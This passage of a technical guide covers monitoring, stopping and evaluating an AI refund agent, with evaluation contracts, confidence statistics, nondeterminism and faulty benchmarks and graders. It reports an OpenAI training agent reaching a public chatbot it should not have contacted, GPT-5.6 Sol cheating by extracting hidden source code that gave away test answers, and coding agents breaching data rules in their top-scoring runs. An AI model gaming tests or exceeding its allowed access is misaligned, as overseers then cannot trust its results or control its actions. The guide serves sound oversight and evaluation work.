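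The deployment's threshold has to allow for the errors the shop already expects. At one disclosure a day, two would occur within the same hour by chance about once every three or four weeks. Each false alarm might pause the agent for half an hour and leave about 40 customers waiting a little longer, which the shop can tolerate. If a faulty update mixed up all the customer records, as in the register's worst scenario, the agent would reach the threshold within about two minutes. The check has to use different information from the agent's filter, for example by comparing each reply with the order number in the customer's own message.

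Detecting a problem does not stop it. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to the newspaper Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The report does not explain the gap. In general, the total delay has three parts:

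total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

A better monitor shortens only the first part. The shop can estimate what the other two would cost. Its agent handles about 83 cases an hour, so if the agent wrongly paid 200 euros in every case, the shop would lose about 4,200 euros in the first 15 minutes and a total of about 46,000 euros after another two and a half hours.

The shop can shorten the decision by making it in advance. If software withdraws the agent's access as soon as it reaches the threshold, nobody has to find a manager at three in the morning. Staff on duty should also be able to stop the agent without asking permission, and the shop should not blame them for a false alarm. (Some laws also require a stop function.)

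The payment service can also limit the loss before anyone notices a problem. If the agent normally pays out 2,500 euros an hour, the service could refuse further refunds once the total reaches 5,000. In the example above, the agent would reach this cap after 18 minutes. The cap would also work if the agent got into a loop and started issuing refunds much faster than customers write in. The cap would not limit disclosures, so the shop still needs the other signal.

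Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If a shop's agent has paid a customer but the order does not show the payment yet, the member of staff who takes over may pay the customer again. The shop should first block new payments by withdrawing the agent's keys, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. It should then compare any unfinished cases with the payment records before staff handle them. Staff need to rehearse the whole procedure and record how long it took, because the shop can't rely on a five-minute limit that nobody has tested.

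The system card lets the head of customer service restart the agent after a stop, which is reasonable after a false alarm. If a hard constraint failed, however, the approval relied on a control that did not work. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and controls, and should be reopened when an important assumption turns out to be wrong. After a hard constraint fails, the operations manager therefore has to make a new admission decision before the agent handles another refund.

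## The evaluation contract: what is agreed before the tests

Software can enforce a payment limit, but most risks in the register depend on how often the refund agent makes mistakes, which the shop has to measure with tests. Before the first test, the evaluators and the operations manager agree on the terms of the evaluation contract.

They write it first because people can dispute the results once they see them. Suppose the agent decides 92% of the test cases correctly and the shop had hoped for 95%. Someone who wants to launch can object that a few cases were unclear, that a crash should not count, or that 92% is better than the staff manage. Each objection may be right. But nobody would have looked for unclear cases if the agent had scored 96%, so objections raised after the results tend to push the score up. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises teams to start testing early,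 while they can still shape the success criteria instead of fitting them to the results. It also counts the tests, thresholds and grading rules as compliance evidence that auditors must be able to inspect.

### What the contract settles

The contract starts with the claim, whose exact wording can change the result. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, examined 192 runs in which agents served simulated retail customers. The agents completed the return correctly in 187 runs, but only 177 passed the benchmark's grading, which covered everything the customer had asked for. In one of the ten disputed runs, the agent returned a thermostat but forgot to change a separate order for a mouse. The shop therefore has to decide whether "handles the request correctly" covers only the refund or every question in the customer's message.

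The contract also has to specify whether blocked attempts count as breaches. In another of Gao's tests, an agent tried to close a support ticket but named the wrong person as responsible. The system blocked the attempt, and the agent then closed the ticket correctly. The run passed because the contract covered only lasting effects. Without this rule, evaluators may disagree on whether such a run is a breach or a success.

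Each claim should refer to an entry in the risk register, because the threshold depends on how much harm the shop can accept. At 2,000 cases a day, a threshold of 95% correct decisions allows 100 wrong ones a day. The shop should choose 95% only if it can accept that many errors, even if the agent reached 95% in a demonstration.

The test cases must contain everything the grader expects the agent to know. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes tasks that leave out a file path the grader assumes, so the test measures whether the agent can guess the path. The same would happen in the shop if graders expected the agent to offer an exchange first but the refund policy didn't mention exchanges.

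The developers should not see the cases used in the final test. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, describe how teams spoil a test by looking at the cases an agent fails and rewriting its instructions until it passes. The new score shows that the agent can handle those cases, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. The paper recommends keeping one set of cases for development and another for the final test. Its protocol, which the paper calls work in progress, would let evaluators run the same checks on agents built with different software.

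Software can help draft a contract. *GroundEval* (2026) describes a program that watches an agent complete a task normally, records its tool calls, evidence and answer, and drafts the terms from them. The program checks the draft for structural faults, such as references to missing documents, and a human reviewer corrects it before anyone uses it for scoring. The review is important because a draft based on one run could repeat the agent's mistakes. If the refund agent didn't check for an earlier refund during that run, the draft might not require that check.

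### A contract for the refund agent

A short contract for the shop could look like this:

| Term | What the shop agrees |
|---|---|
| Version | The agent with the manifest digest on this page |
| Claims | The agent makes the right refund decision in at least 95% of ordinary cases, and it never refunds the same purchase twice |
| Risks | The register entries for wrong decisions and double payments |
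| Cases | 600 different requests, which the evaluators draw at random from last year's mail and keep from the developers |
| Runs | One for each case, all finished before anyone adds up the results |
| Graders | For decisions, two members of staff who agree on the right answers before the tests; for payments, software that reads the payment records |
| Threshold for decisions | Pass with 581 or more correct, fail with 559 or fewer, inconclusive in between |
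| Threshold for double payments | One confirmed double payment blocks approval |
| Missing evidence | The run is unknown. If unknown runs could change a verdict, that verdict is inconclusive |
| Crashes | If the agent causes the crash, the run fails. If the test harness causes it, the evaluators repeat the run once and keep both records |
| Cheating | The run fails. The scorecard also gives the result with these runs left out, and with them counted as successes |
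| Changes | The head of evaluation and the operations manager may agree on changes in writing until either of them sees a result. After that, a change needs a new contract and new cases |

The decision threshold has three ranges because the 600 cases are only a sample, and another 600 would give a slightly different score. The evaluators allow for this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. If the agent gets 581 cases right, the interval runs from 95.1% to 98.0%, entirely above the required 95%. If it gets 559 right, the interval runs from 90.9% to 94.9%, entirely below the requirement. For any score in between, the interval includes 95% and the result is inconclusive.

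### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A rule on cheating can decide the outcome of a test, even for a refund agent. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how the evaluators counted such runs:

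| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves the task under the rules. Counting it as success measures what the model can get past the grader. Leaving out the cheating runs is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. In this case, leaving them out left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

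METR had a standard rule in advance, which was to count cheating as failure. Without one, readers could have quoted 270 hours to make the model look impressive or 11.3 hours to make it look harmless. Even with the rule, METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. When the disputed runs can change the result this much, it depends more on the rule than on the model.

The shop could face the same difficulty. Suppose the evaluators forget to remove a field with the correct decision from the test database, and the agent copies it in 30 of the 600 cases. Of the other 570, it decides 558 correctly and 12 wrongly. If the copied answers count as failures, the agent scores 93.0% and fails. It passes if they count as successes (98.0%) or are left out (97.9%). Under the contract the agent fails, but the scorecard shows all three results, so the manager can see that repairing the test would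 help her more than debating the score.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the contract should fix that wording. It should also specify who controls the results. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them. A shop that tests a vendor's agent should agree beforehand that the vendor can't keep a failed test out of the evidence package.

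### Unknown results and failed tests

The contract also allows results other than pass and fail, because the evidence sometimes supports neither. Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, tested this with agents in small simulated business systems. His software fixes the contract before each run, hides the expected answers from the agent, and compares the system's records from before and after the run.

Of 32 runs, 30 finished. The agents met the contract in 23 of these and broke it in two. The outcome of the other five is unknown because an agent correctly asked which document the customer wanted and nobody answered. A simpler check that looked only for the finished document would have recorded those five as failures.

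The success rate depends on what happens to the unknown runs:

lowest rate = passes ÷ all finished runs = 23 ÷ 30 = 76.7%

highest rate = (passes + unknowns) ÷ all finished runs = 28 ÷ 30 = 93.3%

If Gao had ignored the five unknown runs, he could have reported 23 out of 25, or 92%. The range from 76.7% to 93.3% reflects only those unknown runs and does not account for chance variation, so he warns that it is not a confidence interval. He kept the two unfinished runs in the record separately and did not replace them.

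Missing records can also lead a checker to report failures that never happened. Gao copied the 192 retail runs and removed the fields needed to judge the returns. The basic checker marked every copy as a failure, although the agents had completed the return in 187 of the original runs. A second version of the checker, which first checked whether the evidence was complete, marked every copy as unknown.

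In the shop, a gap in the records could instead hide a failure. Software that searches the payment log for a second refund will find none if the log is empty, and may report that the agent passed. The grader should confirm that the log is complete before searching it for a second refund. Gao's results come from three simple kinds of task and one retail benchmark, and he wrote both the system and the separate program that checked it. But the distinction between a failure and a missing record does not depend on those results.

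Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, goes further and gives each check one of seven states. The examples here are from the shop's test for double payments:

| State | Example | Counts in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable, pass | The agent paid the refund once | Yes |
| Applicable, fail | The agent paid it twice | Yes |
| Not applicable | The customer only asked about opening hours | No |
| Unresolved | The records are complete but fit both one payment and two | No |
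| Evidence invalid | The payment log comes from a different run | No |
| Evidence incomplete | The log ends before the case does | No |
| Evaluator error | The grading software crashed | No |

The last three describe a failure of the test, so they do not count against the agent. They do not count as passes either, because an unknown result is never a pass. Excluding them is fair to the agent, but it lets a poor test produce a good score. In one of Bousetouane's examples, an agent scores 96.1 for avoiding invented facts. It failed two of 16 applicable checks, and eight more checks had no valid result because of evaluator faults. If those eight had worked, the agent could have passed anywhere from 58% to 92% of the 24 checks. The contract should therefore limit how many results may be missing.

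Bousetouane also separates whether a breach happened from how often it happens. If the refund agent pays a customer twice and then handles the same case correctly 20 times, the 20 clean runs suggest that the fault is rare, but the double payment stays on record. A judge model's opinion alone can send an agent to human review but can't block it, even if several models agree. To block the agent, evaluators need a breach established by software or a person, or a use that the organisation has prohibited. (Graders make mistakes of their own, which is another reason for this caution.)

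The author works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the specification, and demonstrates it on evaluations from the company's own test harness. Nobody has yet shown that people make better decisions with seven states than with three.

### AgentAssay's deployment gate

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, turns this kind of contract into a rule that software can apply whenever a developer changes an agent. Each test has a required success rate, θ, and the software calculates a 95% confidence interval from the runs:

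- pass, if the lower end of the interval is at least θ
- fail, if the upper end is below θ
- inconclusive, otherwise

Suppose θ is 85% and the agent's observed success rate stays at 90% as runs are added. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, it is just over 85% and the agent passes.

The gate then combines the verdicts with a measure of how thoroughly the tests cover the agent:

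- deploy, if every test passes and coverage ≥ the agreed minimum
- block, if any test fails
- manual review, if no test fails but at least one is inconclusive, or if coverage is below the minimum

An inconclusive result goes to a person, who can order more runs, narrow the agent's use or accept the uncertainty. A failed test with low coverage fits two of the rules, so the contract should state that blocking takes priority.

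Coverage is the fifth root of the product of five shares: the shares of tools, decision paths, internal states, extreme input values and models that the tests reach. The formula is a weak safeguard for the shop. If the tests skipped only the tool that pays refunds, one of the refund agent's five, coverage would still be 0.8^(1/5), or 96%. A contract should therefore list the tools that the tests must use.

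A large set of tests also produces false alarms. If a good agent has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence before any one test counts as a failure.

He ran 7,605 trials with five models for 227 dollars. The main experiment compared ways of detecting that an agent's behaviour had changed:

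| Method | Runs per comparison | Reported share of changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, which stops when the evidence is strong enough | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored logs | 0 | 94% |

A behavioural fingerprint is a set of 14 numbers that describe a run, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. Fingerprints may well reveal changes that a pass rate hides. But the agents passed every test in the experiment, so the simpler methods had no drop in the pass rate to detect, and their 0% is not a fair measure of them. Bhardwaj is still preparing experiments in which he deliberately makes agents worse. Until he publishes them, it is unclear how many of the detected changes would matter to a user. The paper is also inconsistent about the last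 two methods, giving figures of 79% and 98% for them in other passages.

The 100% saving applies only to versions that have already been run, since stored logs can show how they behaved. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version has no logs until someone runs it.

### How much a clean test proves

Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per test for routine checks. Thirty runs may be enough to notice a large drop in quality, but they are far too few to show that a serious failure is rare.

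The limit of about 3/n used for the hard constraints comes from setting the chance of n clean runs to 5%, where p is the agent's failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shop can now work out what each number of clean runs would allow it to claim with 95% confidence:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate | Failures a day in 2,000 cases |
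|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 299 | 1% | 20 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 5,990 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 1 |

So all 600 cases in the shop's contract could be free of double payments even if the agent made up to ten a day. The payment service should therefore enforce the rule against double payments whatever the tests show. The last row gives the number needed to support the risk register's estimate for disclosures, which the staff had calculated from a guess and a vendor's test.

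Medical researchers use the same calculation, known as the rule of three, when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit, so the shop should not read ten failures a day as a forecast. Evaluators can choose a higher confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small trials. At 99%, the limit after 600 clean runs rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

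A test that requires 5,990 runs without a disclosure is hard to pass. An agent that discloses data in 1 of 2,000 cases would pass only 5% of the time, and an agent ten times better would still fail about one time in four. The contract should therefore say what happens after one disclosure. To allow one disclosure and still support a rate of no more than 1 in 2,000, the evaluators would need about 9,500 runs in total, and they have to choose that plan before they start.

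The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so 5,990 runs would cost about 30,000 to 90,000 dollars. His own experiments used short tasks and cost about 3 cents a run, or about 180 dollars for the same number.

The shop may be able to save runs by testing the agent and its filter separately. Suppose the agent makes three disclosures in 600 cases without the filter, so its disclosure rate is probably no more than 1.3%. The evaluators then run the filter on 299 replies containing another customer's data, and it stops them all, so it probably misses no more than 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives a combined limit of about 1 disclosure in 7,700 cases. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence instead of 95%. More importantly, the 299 replies have to resemble the agent's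 real mistakes. If none of them involves two customers with the same name, the filter has not been tested on the cases it is most likely to miss.

### When the calculation does not apply

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent. Running 20 cases 30 times each gives 600 runs but only 20 situations. Even if the agent handles all 20 correctly, it could still fail every time in up to 14% of the situations that customers bring. Gao likewise warns that repeating or rewording a task does not create a new independent task. Technical problems can also link the runs. Bhardwaj mentions providers that reuse stored answers to identical requests, and models that change during a test.

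The cases also have to resemble real use. Last year's mail contains no questions about this year's returns policy, and some kinds of case may be too rare in the sample to test well. If only 60 of the 600 requests involve customers who share a name, and the agent handles all 60 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for that group is 4.9%, not 0.5%.

The graders must be able to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the shop's graders check only the first message in each case, 5,990 clean runs provide no evidence about disclosures in the second message.

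Adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to make the agent fail, break these assumptions on purpose. If none of 600 attacks succeeds, the formula gives a limit of 0.5%, but the evaluators did not draw their attacks at random from those that customers will try. A customer who finds a working attack can use it a hundred times and post it online. The rate can also overstate the risk in ordinary use. If 12 of the 600 attacks succeed, the agent will fail in fewer than 2% of ordinary cases, because most customers are not attacking it.

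The contract should therefore exclude attacks from the failure rate. For attack tests, it can specify who attacks the agent, for how many hours, with which methods and with how much knowledge of the system. One successful attack on a hard constraint counts as a breach, however many other attacks failed.

### Success several times in a row

A success rate also needs to come with the number of attempts the agent gets. If an agent succeeds in 95% of tasks and the tasks are independent, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of completing eight in a row. A staff member who watches the refund agent handle eight cases would see at least one error about a third of the time.

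Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k. The stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Wattamwar and colleagues cite an agent with 97% on the first measure and about 34% on the second, both for three attempts. They present this as a test result from another source, but the numbers are also what simple arithmetic gives for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time:

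at least one success in three = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

three successes in three = 0.7³ = 34.3%

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick the best of several drafts, but the refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and retrying a payment could pay the customer twice.

Evaluators can estimate pass^k from repeated runs of each task. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, Bousetouane uses a standard formula that divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 3, the estimate is 84 ÷ 120, or 70%. He does not publish this rate for fewer than five tasks.

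Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task gets all eight repeats right on 66% of tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest gets all eight right on 95% of tasks. The second agent is easier to manage, because once the shop has identified the failing tasks, it can send them to staff.

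### Stopping a test early

Evaluators naturally want to stop when the answer looks clear, but a test stopped when the score happens to be high will overstate the agent's quality. Suppose the shop requires 95% correct decisions and the agent's true rate is 90%. In a test of 100 runs, the agent has about a 6% chance of getting at least 95 right. If the evaluators check after every 20 runs and stop as soon as the score so far is 95% or more, the same agent passes about 45% of the time. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because the agent gets five chances to pass and is more likely to reach 95% by luck at the early checks, when there are fewer runs.

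A sequential test allows early stopping without this bias towards passing, because its stopping rules take the repeated checks into account. The method in Bhardwaj's gate keeps a running total. In his example, the agent should succeed in 90% of runs, and the test should catch a drop to 80%:

- a correct answer adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or −0.118
- a wrong answer adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or +0.693
- the agent passes if the total falls to −2.25
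- the agent fails if the total rises to +2.89

One wrong answer cancels about six correct ones. An agent with no errors passes after 20 runs, and one that is always wrong fails after five. The pass and fail limits depend on how often the shop will accept a wrong decision. With these limits, a good agent has about a 5% chance of failing, and an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing.

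Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the test, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. His text gives 52 and 34, but the 34 does not match his formula. His experiments needed only 22 runs because no agent failed a run, which makes the total fall as fast as it can. An agent that makes some errors would usually need more.

The evaluators have to choose the two rates and the two limits before the first run. If they change the limits during the tests, the error rates no longer hold. They should also set a maximum number of runs, and call the result inconclusive if the total is still between the limits after that many runs.

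For hard constraints, the shop can use a simpler stopping rule. The evaluators may stop at the first confirmed double payment, because the contract then rules out approval whatever happens in later runs. They can't stop early just because they haven't seen one. If they planned 5,990 clean runs and stop after 600, they can claim only an upper bound of 0.5% on the double-payment rate.

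## The test manifest and repeating the tests

The test manifest records what the evaluators did, which often differs for innocent reasons from what they promised in the evaluation contract. For example, a server may crash, or a test case may turn out to make no sense. If the manifest leaves out these events, an auditor can't tell an accident from a run that someone dropped because the agent failed it.

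### What the manifest records

After testing the refund agent on the contract's 600 ordinary cases, the evaluators could file this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contract | Version 1, which both parties signed on 2 March, before the first run |
| Test set | Version 3, with 600 cases, and its digest |
| Agent version | The digest of the version manifest, which the evaluators compared with the running agent before and after the tests |
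| Environment image | Copy 12 of the test order database, payment service and mail system, with the clock set to the day each customer wrote |
| Seeds | 4417 for drawing the cases from last year's mail; none for the model, because the vendor's service does not accept one |
| Runs | 605 between 9 and 11 March: one for each case, and five repeats |
| Graders | Two members of staff with version 2 of the grading instructions; version 1.4 of the software that reads the payment records |
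| Logs | All 605 runs, with every message, tool call, tool result, payment record and verdict |
| Failed runs | The test harness crashed in five cases. Three repeats finished, and two crashed again. The agent itself crashed in two other cases, which count as wrong |
| Excluded runs | None. Three cases are unknown: the two that crashed twice, and one with an incomplete payment log |
| Deviations | On 10 March, an evaluator added up the first 300 results, although the contract did not allow this until all runs had finished |
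| Result | 583 correct, 14 wrong, 3 unknown |

The environment image is a saved copy of everything around the agent during the tests. It includes the clock because the agent has to work out whether a return is late. If the test system used today's date, every request from last year's mail would look late.

A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same sequence of random choices. With the seed and the mail archive, an auditor can repeat the draw and confirm that the evaluators did not pick easy cases.

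The agent passes because its score would be 583 even if all three unknown cases were wrong, and the contract's threshold is 581. The early count broke the contract but probably did no harm, since the evaluators still ran all 600 cases. The auditor can check this from the times in the logs.

Published studies can also account for their missing runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of coding agents on one task. Of the 116 runs started in the first part of the study, 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score. A reader who saw only the 103 scores would not know how often an agent produced nothing usable.

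Digests reveal changes to the files in the manifest, but unchanged files can still belong to the wrong test. Gao made 48 altered copies of the records from six runs, for example by changing the seed or the specification linked to them. A check that only compared digests missed the fault in 36. The auditor also has to confirm that the contract, agent version, test set and logs all refer to the same runs.

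### Four depths of rechecking

An auditor can recheck a result in four ways, which differ in cost and in the access they need:

| Depth | What it can catch | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from the logs | Arithmetic mistakes, dropped runs, a threshold that someone changed after the tests | The contract, the manifest and the verdict on each run |
| Regrade the logs | Wrong verdicts and rule-breaking that the graders missed | The full logs, the correct answers, the grading instructions, and permission to read customers' mail |
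| Rerun the tests | A lucky result, a false or incomplete log, an agent that has changed | The agent, the test cases, the environment image and money for the runs |
| Write new tests | Faulty, leaked or unrepresentative test cases | The agent, a test environment and people who know the work |

Recomputing the refund score takes minutes. Regrading 600 cases at five minutes each takes 50 hours, but it can reveal problems that recomputing the score would miss. In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays, under rules about which data they could use for each purpose. The researchers checked the delivered programs from 312 runs and found rule breaches in only ten, but those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

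Rerunning a test cannot show that the test is too narrow. The agents in that study had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored them on other flights from the same year. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. More runs on the 2006 flights would have kept producing the larger figure. The shop could have a similar problem if it tests only on last year's mail and customers now ask about different products.

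### Why identical settings give different outputs

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it scores every possible next token, and software uses the scores to choose one. The choice involves chance unless a setting called temperature is zero, in which case the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output.

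Commercial services can still give different outputs at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the last digit. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), the order of the additions can depend on the batch, and the resulting tiny difference can change which token the model outputs when two have almost equal scores. The refund agent's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number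 and type of processors can also change a model's responses.

A single different token can change the rest of an agent's run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same software-repair task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first run and to check the source code more generally in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

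An agent's surroundings add more variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that, given the same message, might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. A seed can make the random choice of tokens repeatable, but it can't keep a database record unchanged or prevent a timeout.

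Organisations that run a model themselves can remove much of the numerical variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open-source software that gives the same output however requests are batched, but reduces performance by about 34%. Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that helps customers notice changes to its system, but that OpenAI warns identical requests may still get slightly different answers.

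Repeating a run exactly helps evaluators investigate a particular failure, such as a double payment. It doesn't help them measure how often the agent fails, because they would only see the same run again.

### Comparing a rerun with the original

An auditor who reruns the tests should expect a somewhat different score and has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. To measure how large chance differences can be, Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and scaffold ten times at each of two temperatures. Each run covered all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of software-repair tasks checked by engineers. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

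Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores repeatable. One agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Another agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. Evaluators who lower the temperature to make a test repeatable may therefore test a much worse agent than the one customers will use.

The number of repetitions needed to detect a real difference between two agents depends on the usual spread between identical tests, measured as a standard deviation:

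tests per agent ≈ 15.7 × (spread ÷ difference)²

With a spread of 1.5 points, the middle value in the study, the evaluators need nine tests of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Each test is a full pass through all 500 tasks.

These figures come from software repair and may not apply to refunds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to estimate the spread under their own conditions before they treat a small difference as an improvement. The spread on a single task can be very large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third, although the researchers had reset the software to the same state each time.

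A vendor's comparison of two agents may be unreliable if it rests on a few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared two pairings on only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

For the refund agent, the auditor can compare the two runs case by case. Suppose a rerun gives 574 correct decisions instead of 583, because 15 cases went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If the agent is the same as before, each of these 21 cases was equally likely to switch in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would then happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the rerun gives only weak evidence of a change. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would happen less than 0.2% of the time, so after such a result the auditor should look for a change in the agent or its surroundings.

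The rerun still matters for the decision because 574 falls in the contract's inconclusive range. The shop shouldn't simply keep the higher score. The contract should specify in advance how to combine a rerun with the original, and the file should include both results. Combining them gives a better estimate, but only for these 600 cases.

### Faulty tests

A test can also give the same wrong result every time. OpenAI audited two widely used benchmarks in 2026 and found many faults in both.

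OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark) had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

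Many of the faulty tests were too strict. One required a function name, "get_annotation", that the problem description never mentioned, so it failed correct solutions that used another name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. In one case, the tests covered three faults but the description covered only one.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after another audit in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Of these, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's separate audit of the whole set,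 which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Broken tests can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests probably accepted incomplete work, and some models may have known or guessed what the tests checked for.

The shop's tests could have the same faults. A test that expects one refund of 80 euros would fail an agent that correctly refunds two items at 40 euros each. A test that checks only the amount would pass an agent that refunds the wrong order.

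Evaluators usually look for faulty tests among the cases the agent failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This finds tests that are too strict but misses ones that are too lenient, so it can only raise the score. The shop should therefore review a random sample of the 583 passes as carefully as the 14 failures. If it finds a faulty test, the manifest should keep the original result and show the corrected one beside it.

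### Faulty graders

A sound test can still be graded wrongly, particularly by a judge model. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks adapted from other benchmarks. A judge model graded 4,096 of the 9,218 runs, alone or together with fixed rules. The researchers then looked for cases where the judge gave credit without evidence that the agent had done the work.

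Software first picked out 182 suspicious scores, such as credit for a run with no required file. A second judge model reviewed the logs and final files of these runs, and confirmed that 143 of the scores were unsupported. They fell into five patterns:

| Pattern | What the judge model gave credit for | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated the same steps without progress until it ran out of room for more text | 86 |
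| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the answer in its grading instructions for the agent's answer | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but no tool ran | 20 |
| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one case, an agent asked to find anomalies in a table replied that there were none. The judge credited it with finding both anomalies, which appeared only in the grading instructions. In another case, the agent put the right answer in text that looked like a command to write a file, but it never wrote the file. The refund agent could similarly write "refund 80 euros" in a reply without calling the payment service, so the contract requires graders to read the payment records.

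The 143 errors are 3.5% of the runs the judge graded. The 12 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware accounted for 124 of the errors, and the 30 commercial models for 19. If a judge model wrongly passed 3.5% of the shop's 600 cases, it would add 21 to the score. An agent with 562 correct decisions would then appear to have 583, and would pass instead of getting an inconclusive result.

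The audit covered only undeserved credit, so it did not correct cases where the judge failed good work. As a check, human experts graded 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the corrected scores by 0.049. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models under test, and some of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which made several of the other models.

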